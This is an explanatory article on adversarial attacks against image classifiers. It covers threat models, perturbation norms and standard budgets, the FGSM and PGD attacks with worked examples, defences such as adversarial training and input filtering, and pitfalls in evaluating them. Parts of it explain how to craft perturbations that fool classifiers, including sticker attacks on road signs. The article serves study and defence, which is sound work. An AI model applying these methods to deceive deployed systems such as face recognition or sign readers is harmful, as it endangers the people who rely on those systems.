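# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and how defences against them are scored

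## What is an adversarial example, and what does a defence try to do?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that the classifier mislabels it. The limits usually keep the change so small that a person would give the original and the changed picture the same label, and often could not tell them apart. A defence is any change to the classifier, its training or the images it receives that is meant to help it label such pictures correctly.

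Adversarial attacks matter most where someone gains from a wrong label, as in face recognition or malware detection. They are also relevant to understanding what classifiers learn, since a classifier can score very well on ordinary photographs and still change its answer after an edit that no person would notice.

### Pixels, scores and gradients

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each is a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). A grey image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Classifier software usually divides these numbers by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and one step of brightness becomes 1/255, or about 0.004. A change of eight steps is therefore 8 on the first scale and 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second, so a reported size is ambiguous unless the scale is given.

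Read off row by row, the grid becomes one long list of numbers, a vector. Its length depends on the collection of images, and most experiments in this field use one of four public collections:

| Collection | Content | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
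| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 100 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs | varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 | 150,528 at that crop | 1,000 |

The ImageNet row describes the 1,000-class version that researchers use for most classification tests. The CIFAR images are tiny, and they remain popular largely because attacks and training on them take little compute.

A neural network takes the vector and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. For example, if a three-class network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, softmax turns these into roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it labels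 correctly.

Training needs a single number, called the loss, to measure how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. For the cat above, it is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. If the cat and dog logits were swapped, the answer would be wrong and the loss would rise to about 1.41.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. During training, software computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The same calculation can be run with the weights fixed and the pixels treated as adjustable. The result, called the input gradient, has one slope per pixel value, which is positive where a brighter value would raise the loss and negative where a darker one would. An attacker can use it to decide which way to push every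 pixel at once, and obtaining it takes about as much computation as one training step on that image.

### The first discoveries

People evaded simpler learned classifiers before they evaded deep networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. It credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that an attacker could use gradients to fool more complex models.

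*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; online copy 2017) describes an attacker who can change an input by a limited total amount and, within that limit, pushes the classifier's score as far towards the wrong answer as possible. In a small demonstration, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. They then altered a 3 step by step, with a cap of 5,000 grey levels summed over the image, or an average of just over six per pixel. The classifier labelled the altered digit a 7, though it looked only faintly like one.

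Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reversed the problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by fixing the wrong label in advance and searching for the smallest change that would produce it, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They coined the name "adversarial examples" and reported that the search succeeded for every image on every network they studied. Their illustrations include ordinary photographs that AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, labelled correctly before the change and as "ostrich" after it. The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on a 0 to 1 scale, or less than two brightness steps.

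The paper's comparison with random noise is perhaps its most telling result. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1, enough to make the digits hard for a person to read, still left about half of them correctly classified. This shows that the networks are vulnerable to certain directions of change rather than fragile in general. Random sampling almost never hits these directions, but an optimiser finds them quickly. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images.

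Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a much faster, single-step attack and a reason why it works. The attack computes the input gradient once, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Their best-known example is a picture of a panda that another ImageNet network, GoogLeNet, labelled a gibbon after each pixel changed by about the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can hold. On MNIST they allowed a far larger change, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after the change. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

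The reason they gave is that many small changes add up. In a linear model, the gap between two class scores is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε, always in the harmful direction, and the weights have average size m, the gap shifts by ε × m × n. With ε = 8/255, m = 0.01 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, the shift is about 0.96, nearly enough to close the one-point gap between cat and dog in the example above. With the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, it is about 47. If the changes had random signs, most of them would cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical shift on the CIFAR image would be only about 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

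Not everyone accepts this as a complete explanation. Szegedy and his co-authors had pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of images, and later researchers have argued that networks rely on patterns that predict the label in the training data but mean nothing to a human eye. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues reviewed several such explanations in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) and called the cause an open question, though researchers have developed defences without an agreed answer.

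### Four kinds of defence

**Adversarial training** fits the model to attacked images. Each training step runs an attack on the current batch of images, then updates the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. The attack uses the latest weights each time because the network may no longer misclassify adversarial examples made against earlier weights.

**Input filtering and purification** clean the image before the classifier sees it. A filter might blur the image or round its pixel values. A purifier often uses a generative model, which has learned what natural images look like, to rebuild the image without the suspected perturbation. Developers can add either step to an existing classifier without retraining it, which is much of the appeal.

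**Detection with rejection** adds a test for suspicious inputs and leaves any it flags unlabelled. It rejects some clean images along with adversarial ones, and an attacker has to get past the detector as well as the classifier.

**Certified methods** prove that no change within the stated limit alters the label of a particular image. Randomised smoothing, the most scalable of them, has the classifier label many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common label, which gives a statistical guarantee. Formal verification instead analyses the network's arithmetic directly, and the computation required grows steeply with the size of the network.

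*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of whether AI agents can break published defences, lists the first three together as the approaches that most defences follow. NIST names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the classes that have held up, and does not include filters or purifiers. It also notes a drawback of each class it names. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy and requires much more computation, while smoothing also lowers accuracy and typically certifies only some of the test images. NIST also reports a result that detecting adversarial examples in order to reject them is as hard as building a defence in the first place.

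Adversarial training has the longest record of measured gains. When Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a network on a mixture of clean and attacked digits, its error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, as a control, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%. The benefit came from the direction of the perturbation, which fits the earlier finding about noise. However, when the improved network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%, a weakness that the error rate doesn't measure.

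Three years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form it still has. They wrote the goal as two nested problems:

min over weights θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss, L, as large as possible. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small. If the developer could solve both exactly and bring the loss near zero, no allowed change would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used. In practice, developers use an attack to approximate the inner maximum, and the approximation is only as good as the attack. Using a stronger, many-step attack, Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and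 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks in their own test suite. They also found that networks needed considerably more capacity to resist attack than to classify clean images.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Those last figures are qualified with "against the strongest attacks in their own test suite", and every figure from an attack needs a similar qualifier. One altered image is enough to show that a classifier is vulnerable on some image, and anybody can check it by running the classifier. Showing that the classifier is safe on that image requires ruling out every allowed change. On a CIFAR image with a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, which makes up to about 10^3,780 candidates, far too many to try. An attack tries only some of them, so when it finds no adversarial example, either none exists or the search missed it.

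The 2013 work already contains a case of the second kind. Besides digit classifiers, Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any. A linear detector nearly always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but the attack had stalled because their score was almost flat around most of the malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and gave no direction to follow. The researchers then added a second term to the attack's objective that drew each file towards the features of known harmless ones, and the attack evaded the same networks far more often.

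Mądry and his co-authors acknowledged that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst allowed change, but they gathered evidence that theirs came close. For several images, they started the attack from 100,000 random points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good reason to think that similar gradient-following attacks would do no better on those networks. They conceded that it does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. The evidence also doesn't show how close the attack would come against a defence of another design, whose gradients may be flat or misleading.

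Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on a defence's accuracy against a fully capable attacker, and a better attack can only lower it. Certified methods prove a lower limit, which is often well below the accuracy measured under attack. Confidence in a defence without a proof depends on how hard and how cleverly people have tried to break it. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty defences that passed peer review but that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

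## What may the attacker change, and what may the attacker know?

An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a ship, and the label "ship" would then be correct. Judging whether an attack succeeded therefore requires a threat model, which defines the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In one possible threat model for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attacker wants any wrong label, may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale, and knows everything about the classifier and its defence. Changing any of these conditions can greatly change the classifier's score.

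Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, put this in symbols. They write Δ for the set of allowed changes. For an image x with correct label y, an attack succeeds if it finds a change δ such that

arg max over classes c of f(x + δ)_c ≠ y, with δ in Δ

where f(x + δ)_c is the score that the classifier gives class c. In words, the change is allowed and the classifier's top answer for the changed picture is wrong. Researchers typically choose Δ so that y remains the true label of every picture it permits. If Δ were large enough to turn a 3 into a real 7, the classifier could lose a point for reading the picture correctly.

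### NIST's vocabulary

Terms vary between papers, and NIST's taxonomy is the nearest thing to an official vocabulary. The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The broadest goals are to make a system unavailable, to make it give wrong outputs (an "integrity violation") and to extract private information. Attacks that use adversarial examples belong to the second group, and NIST calls them evasion attacks. They require "testing data control", the ability to alter the inputs of a trained model.

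An attacker who can also tamper with the training images can, for example, mount a backdoor attack by planting a pattern in some of them and later adding the same pattern to a test image to trigger an error. Tests of robust accuracy don't cover such attacks, because they assume that the training data and the code are sound.

In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks against AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the draft by Hamin et al. (2026), again classifies attacks by life-cycle stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge. It replaces the 2025 edition's "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order to US agencies that is described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The 2025 definitions still apply until NIST finalises the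 draft.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker chose in advance. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead a face recognition system. A wearer who only wants to go unrecognised can use an untargeted attack, but passing for a particular person requires a targeted one.

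Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted goal is never harder to reach. Croce and colleagues use the untargeted goal in their definition. The difference in difficulty is large when many classes resemble each other. ImageNet, for example, includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. An untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the classifier mistake one breed of terrier for another, but a targeted attack aiming for "ostrich" fails if it gets the same result.

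The choice of target can matter as much as the choice between the two goals. In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) tested defences for a classifier that sorts US road signs into 18 classes. They attacked 40 pictures of stop signs, targeting each of the 17 wrong classes. Against the undefended classifier, the attack success rate averaged 49% across the 17 targets but reached 90% for the easiest one. They suggest that the loss may slope more steeply towards some labels than others. They count an attack as successful if it changes the label at all, so even a "targeted" success rate needs a note on what was counted.

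### Four measures of the size of a change

Most threat models for images limit the attacker's capability with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number for their overall size. Suppose a tiny picture has four values, and an attacker changes them by +3, 0, −4 and 0 brightness steps. The four norms in common use give four different sizes:

| Norm | How to compute it | Size of the example | What a limit on it allows |
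|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (L-infinity) | the largest single change, ignoring signs | 4 | every value may move, but none by more than the limit |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | 5 | many small moves or a few large ones |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 7 | a fixed total of movement, spread or concentrated at will |
| L0 | number of values that change | 2 | a few values may change by any amount |

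The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of the attacker's change, measured in the chosen norm. Croce and colleagues write the set of allowed changes as Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}, where ‖δ‖ is the norm of the change δ. The changed pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1 to form a valid image.

An L∞ limit applies to each value separately, so changing one value leaves the attacker just as much room to change the others. The attacker may as well move every value by the full ε, as Goodfellow's one-step attack does. Under an L2 limit, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. Because the norm squares each change, moving one value by 10 steps uses as much of the limit as moving 100 values by 1 step each. Under an L1 limit, the same 10-step move uses only as much as moving 10 values by 1 step each. Biggio and his co-authors set an L1 limit of 5,000 grey levels for turning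 a 3 into a 7.

L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count the same, but researchers call it one anyway. The L0 size of an attack also depends on whether one counts pixels or values. A colour pixel holds three values, so an attack that changes ten pixels has an L0 size of 10 if one counts pixels and up to 30 if one counts values.

### The standard budgets

Croce and colleagues fixed one budget per norm for each collection of images on their leaderboard. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of the leaderboard's models with ordinary classifiers, found four of these settings in use:

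| Images | Norm | Budget on the 0 to 1 scale | Budget in brightness steps | Models in Bunzel's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | 8 per value | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 127.5 in total length | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 8/255 | 8 per value | 38 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 | 4 per value | 30 |

These numbers are conventions. Croce and colleagues took them from the existing literature, reasoning that an ordinary test image should keep its true label under any change within the budget. This rules out very large budgets, but it isn't a reason to choose 8 steps over 7 or 9. How well such limits match human perception or the behaviour of real attackers is a separate question.

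Researchers keep using these numbers because they make results comparable. A developer who uses adversarial training has to choose a budget for the attacks in training, and Croce and colleagues test each model under the same kind of limit that its developer trained for. A classifier trained and tested at 6/255 may be good, but nobody can rank it against the 98 models tested at 8/255.

A sensible budget also depends on the images. The perturbation of 0.25 that Goodfellow and his co-authors allowed on MNIST digits would ruin a photograph. The statement that a classifier "resists perturbations of 8/255" is therefore incomplete without the norm and the dataset.

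The two CIFAR-10 settings are easy to mistake for a stricter and a looser version of one test. If an attacker moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255, which the L∞ budget permits, the L2 length of the change is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

or about three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5. To stay within 0.5, an attacker who changes all the values equally can move each by only 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps. An attacker who wants to move values by the full 8 steps can afford to do so for 254 of them, about one in twelve.

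The L2 budget also permits changes that the L∞ budget forbids. An attacker who changes only one value can move it by 0.5, which is 127.5 steps, or about sixteen times the L∞ limit. Small enough changes satisfy both limits, but neither set of permitted changes contains the other. No formula converts robust accuracy under one budget into robust accuracy under the other, and a classifier can do well on one test and badly on the other.

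Bunzel calls an L2 budget of 0.5 a weaker threat than an L∞ budget of 8/255. That is reasonable as a comparison of the total change each budget allows, given the factor of three and a half, but a classifier that survives the L∞ test may still fail the L2 test.

How much change a budget allows also depends on the size of the image. If an attacker spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, each value moves by a third of a brightness step, and rounding removes the change when the picture is saved in 8-bit form. Moving every value by ImageNet's L∞ budget of 4/255 gives a change with an L2 length of about 6.1. That is three and a half times the largest L2 length possible under CIFAR-10's L∞ budget, even though the CIFAR-10 budget lets each value move twice as far.

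### Patches, rotations and colour changes

A norm depends only on how much each pixel value changes, not on where the pixel is in the picture or what it depicts, so it describes some realistic changes badly.

In a patch attack, the attacker may change the pixels in a small region however they like, but no others. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers about 2.4% of a CIFAR image. If it turns black pixels white, its L∞ size is 1, the largest possible, and its L2 size is √75, or about 8.7, more than seventeen times the standard L2 budget. An L0 limit of 75 values would allow this patch, but it would also allow changes to 75 values scattered across the image, which a patch attack does not.

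Patches matter because people can make them out of paper. NIST describes an attack in which researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs, and Raju and Lipasti used a simulated version of it. The attack multiplies the change by a mask of zeros and ones so that only the sign changes. It also penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and it aligns the stickers with the sign in the photograph. Another restriction is the universal perturbation, where the attacker has to find a single small change that causes errors on most pictures instead of tailoring one to each.

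Rotations and shifts keep a picture's content but move it to different pixels. An extreme case is a picture of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black and white. If the attacker shifts it sideways by one pixel, black and white swap at every pixel. On a CIFAR-sized picture, the L2 length of this change is 55.4, the largest possible, though a person would see the same stripes.

Colour changes can also exceed an L∞ budget without disguising what the picture shows. Brightening a photograph by 10% raises a pixel value of 200 by 20, well over the limit of 8. Croce and colleagues list colour and spatial changes among researchers' attempts to build threat models closer to human perception. They also mention limits based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures roughly how much brightness must move across the picture, and how far.

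A defence that works against one kind of change may not work against another. Raju and Lipasti designed their defences for stickers, assuming that the attacker changes only part of the picture and that neighbouring values should normally be similar. When they let the attacker change every pixel by up to 8/255, all the defences failed against only ten steps of PGD (projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the gradient repeatedly). They found this unsurprising and concluded that developers should build defences for a restricted class of attacks.

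Croce and colleagues also keep a leaderboard for common corruptions, which imitate naturally occurring changes to images. No attacker chooses these corruptions, and the score is an average over their types and severities. It measures how reliable a classifier is in poor conditions, but a classifier that scores well can still fail when an attacker searches for the worst change.

### What the attacker knows

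Two attackers who may make exactly the same changes can still differ in how easily they find a harmful one. NIST uses "white-box" for full knowledge of the system and "black-box" for little or none, with "gray-box" for anything between, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its weights. For image classifiers a finer division is useful:

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can use | Usual name |
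|---|---|---|
| Full access | weights, gradients and details of the defence | white-box |
| Scores only | the score for each class, for any picture submitted | black-box, score-based |
| Labels only | the top answer, for any picture submitted | black-box, decision-based |
| A substitute model | gradients of another classifier, in the hope that its adversarial examples also fool the real one | black-box, transfer |
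| No knowledge of the defence | often everything about the classifier except the defence in front of it | oblivious |

An attacker learns much more from scores than from labels. If a small change lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.66, an attacker who sees the score knows that the change helped, but one who sees only the label learns very little, because it is still "cat". Query access of either kind is realistic, since cloud companies sell it and NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker with a substitute model may need no queries.

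The oblivious attacker, in the last row of the table, differs in kind from the others. This attacker may have all the classifier's weights and lack only knowledge of the filter that cleans each picture before the classifier sees it. Not knowing about the filter can matter more than not having the weights.

Suppose an attacker may change each brightness value in a picture by at most 8, and a filter rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the classifier. The filter turns a value of 134 into 128. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter computes a change on the bare classifier and lowers this value by 8, to 126. The filter rounds that to 128 as well, so the classifier receives the same value as without the attack. An attacker who knows about the rounding would look for values close to a rounding boundary. Raising this one by 3, to 137, makes the filter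 return 144, so the classifier receives a change of 16, twice the attacker's limit.

Blurring is less abrupt, but it benefits from the same ignorance on the attacker's part. An attack on the classifier alone stops once it finds a change that fools the classifier, whether or not that change would survive blurring. If the filter weakens the change even slightly, the classifier may label the picture correctly again. The developer sees the attack success rate drop and credits the filter with a protection that depends on the attacker not knowing about it.

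Raju and Lipasti's first experiment was a test of this kind. They made adversarial stop signs against the undefended network, then tested them on the same network with a blur added. Blurring the input over a 5 × 5 window lowered the attack success rate from 90% to 67.5%. Blurring the output of the network's first layer instead lowered it to 17.5%, but accuracy on clean stop signs also fell, from 100% to 87.5%. They called this a black-box test, but "oblivious" describes it better, because the attack had access to the network's gradients and did not account for the blur.

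They then trained networks with built-in blurring filters and gave the attacker all the weights. Against the network with a 5 × 5 filter, the attack succeeded on up to 47.5% of the pictures, depending on the target. The comparison with 17.5% is only suggestive, because the second network learned its filter in training and the first had a fixed one. But it does show that we can infer little from the oblivious result about an attacker who knows the filter.

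An attacker who has the weights may also fail to make good use of them. Raju and Lipasti went on to design a separate attack against each defence, called an adaptive attack. One of their defences discourages the network from passing on fine detail, and at worst it had let 10% of the ordinary white-box attacks succeed. They reported that its robustness dropped by 30% against the attack designed for it. Another defence penalises differences between neighbouring values. Ordinary white-box attacks succeeded against it 17.5% of the time, and the adaptive attack raised that to at most 20%. Judged by the ordinary attacks alone, the first defence would wrongly have seemed the stronger of the two.

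NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box attacks and says researchers need to evaluate defences against strong ones. It assumes this much knowledge so that the test covers the worst case. An attacker with full access can do everything an attacker with only scores or labels can, so a classifier that survives the best attack with full access also survives every attacker with less access but the same goal and budget. Surviving an attacker with little knowledge doesn't show that the classifier would survive an informed one.

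The protection that secrecy gives is also hard to measure, because a test can estimate how often an attack succeeds but not how long the design will stay secret. An employee may leak it, a developer may publish the code, or an attacker may guess that a popular filter is in use. Cryptographers follow a rule set out by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In an image defence, the closest equivalent to a key is a fresh random choice for each picture. The attacker may know that the defence adds random noise, and how much, without knowing which noise it will add next.

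Full access is arguably unrealistic, and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical. A company that keeps its model on its own servers may reasonably care most about attackers who can only send it pictures. It can test for them, as long as it lets them learn from their queries and allows for the possibility that they suspect a filter. Even a fully oblivious test can show whether a new filter stops adversarial pictures that were already in circulation before it was installed.

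## How do attacks that use the model's gradients work?

An attacker with full access to a classifier can compute the input gradient, the slope of the loss for every pixel value, and can use it on either of two problems. In one, the attacker fixes a perturbation budget and looks for the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible. In the other, the attacker looks for the smallest change that causes an error. In symbols:

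- largest loss: maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- smallest change: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the classifier mislabelling x + δ

In both problems, every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1. An exact answer to the smallest-change problem would show whether an attack can succeed at any given budget. If the smallest harmful change to a picture has size 0.086, an attacker can cause an error with a budget of 0.09 but not 0.08. However, solving this problem usually takes more computation, and a test of robust accuracy only requires checking whether an attack can succeed at one budget.

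### A classifier small enough to attack by hand

Take a "picture" of three values, x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), and a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and offset b = −0.4. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results and adds b. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The score here is

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3

so the answer is "cat", which we will suppose is correct. The attacker has to bring the score down by 0.3 to reach the decision boundary, where it is zero, and then go slightly further.

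Under an L∞ limit, the smallest change that reaches the boundary moves all three values by the same amount, the first and third down and the second up. Moving each by t lowers the score by (2 + 1 + 0.5) × t, so the boundary is at t = 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086. Under an L2 limit, the smallest change moves each value in proportion to its weight. This gives (−0.114, +0.057, −0.029), with a length of 0.3/√5.25, or about 0.131. Each change is the smallest only under its own norm, since the L∞ change has an L2 length of 0.148 and the L2 change moves one value by 0.114.

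### The fast gradient sign method

The single-step attack that Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced has the name fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It treats the loss of a network as if it were linear near the picture:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss for value i. An L∞ limit lets the attacker choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ is ε for a positive slope and −ε for a negative one, so the best change is

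δ = ε × sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the slopes, ignoring signs. Under an L2 limit, the same approximation gives δ = ε × g/‖g‖₂, which keeps the proportions of the gradient.

For the three-value classifier, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), or 0.554 at a score of 0.3. Its gradient is (−0.851, +0.426, −0.213), so a sign step with ε = 0.1 changes the picture to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The score falls to −0.05 and the label becomes "dog". The loss rises to 0.718, slightly more than the 0.703 given by the approximation, because the loss curves upwards.

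No other change within the budget would lower this score more. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a classifier of this kind. They trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and an FGSM step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so a direction that helps the attack at first may stop helping partway through a large step. The problem is clearest when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ran a targeted version of FGSM against an ImageNet network and let it change each picture as much as it needed to. It reached a randomly chosen target class for only 2% of the pictures. They reached the target for 99% when they instead took many small sign steps and recomputed the gradient each time.

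### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard form of this repeated attack. The name comes from optimisation, where the usual task is to make a quantity smaller, and an attacker who raises the loss is lowering its negative. Under an L∞ limit it works as follows:

1. **Random start.** Add to each value of the picture a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. **Signed step.** Compute the gradient at the current picture and move every value by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
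3. **Projection.** If any value is now more than ε from its original, pull it back to exactly ε away.
4. **Clipping.** Pull any value below 0 up to 0, and any value above 1 down to 1.
5. **Repetition.** Repeat the step, projection and clipping a fixed number of times.
6. **Restarts.** Run the whole procedure again from other random starts. The attack succeeds on the picture if any run finds an error.

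The table shows a run on the three-value classifier with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04.

| Stage | Change from the original picture | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | (+0.05, −0.08, +0.02) | 0.49 |
| Step 1 | (+0.01, −0.04, −0.02) | 0.35 |
| Step 2 | (−0.03, 0.00, −0.06) | 0.21 |
| Step 3 | (−0.07, +0.04, −0.10) | 0.07 |
| Step 4 | (−0.10, +0.08, −0.10) | −0.03 |
| Step 5 | (−0.10, +0.10, −0.10) | −0.05 |

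By bad luck, this start made the picture look more like a cat. In step 4, the signed step alone would have moved the first value to −0.11 and the third to −0.14, so projection returned both to −0.10. Clipping changed nothing here, but if a value had started at 0.95, clipping would have limited its upward change to 0.05. The run ends at the same point FGSM reached in one step, because repeating the step gains nothing on a linear model. Under an L2 limit, the attacker steps along the gradient rather than its sign, and projection shrinks the whole change whenever its length exceeds ε.

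Repeating the gradient step does make attacks on neural networks stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, and its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. Their MNIST network, attacked with a budget of 0.3, had 93.2% accuracy after 40 PGD steps from one start, 91.8% after 100 steps from one start, and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starts. Each network's weights were the same under every attack, so more than ten points of the CIFAR-10 network's apparent robustness to FGSM came from the weakness of the attack.

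The gap can be far larger if the developer also trained the network on FGSM. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large budgets, such a network overfits to the narrow set of pictures FGSM produces and has no robustness to PGD. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained and tested their network with the same one-step attack, so the 17.9% error rate they reported may make it look more robust than it is.

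Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting when it happens abruptly. The doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) shows it starting at the ninth pass through the data in a training run with a budget of 16/255. Lin traces it to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", patterns in the weights that defeat the one-step attack without making the network robust.

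Restarts help because an image usually has many separate adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues found that the end points of different runs had similar losses but were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region.

### Step size and number of steps

If the steps are too short, the attacker may never use the whole budget. Five steps of 0.01 from the unmodified three-value picture move each value by 0.05 and lower the score only to 0.125. The attack fails, and a careless tester would report the picture as safe at a budget of 0.1. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 brightness levels for their budget of 8, so even seven steps could cross most of the allowed range.

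*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD was weaker than FGSM on two sets of cybersecurity records, although PGD is meant to refine FGSM. This was at a step size of 0.01; PGD overtook FGSM only at 0.05 or more. The paper considers the effect specific to normalised tabular data, but an image attack has the same weakness if its steps can't add up to the perturbation budget.

Steps can also be too long. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, tests PGD settings on 1,000 pictures. The attack used the gradients of some detectors, and its success was measured on a different one. With ten steps and a budget of 8/255, a step size of 0.01 gave an attack success rate of 64.8%. Steps of 0.03, about as large as the budget, gave 57.6%, and steps of 0.05 gave 40.1%. When the budget doubled to 16/255, 0.03 worked best. The exact figures may not carry over to direct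 attacks, because these attacks had to transfer between detectors, but they are a good reason not to copy a step size from an experiment with a different budget.

Taking the sign of the gradient causes part of the difficulty. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that signed steps differ in size from true gradient steps and may fail to converge even on convex problems, which are normally easy. If the highest loss lies 0.005 away and every step is 0.01 long, the attack overshoots, turns back and overshoots again. Shrinking the steps over time fixes this, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a later variant, Auto-PGD, that halves its step size when progress stalls.

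### What the path of an attack can tell

Recording the loss after each step shows whether it levels off. Mądry and colleagues found that it did after a small number of steps. A flat curve suggests that more steps of the same kind would raise the loss little, though the attack may have stopped at a poor local maximum or lost a usable gradient.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) examined these paths for three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network. The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. He concluded that loss curves do not reliably distinguish strong networks from weak ones.

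The experiment does not support that conclusion, because Durgule drew the curves at an attack budget of 0.1 but measured those two accuracies at 0.2. At 0.1, the networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26% in his results, so one would expect similar curves. A fair comparison would use the curves at 0.2, which he recorded but did not present.

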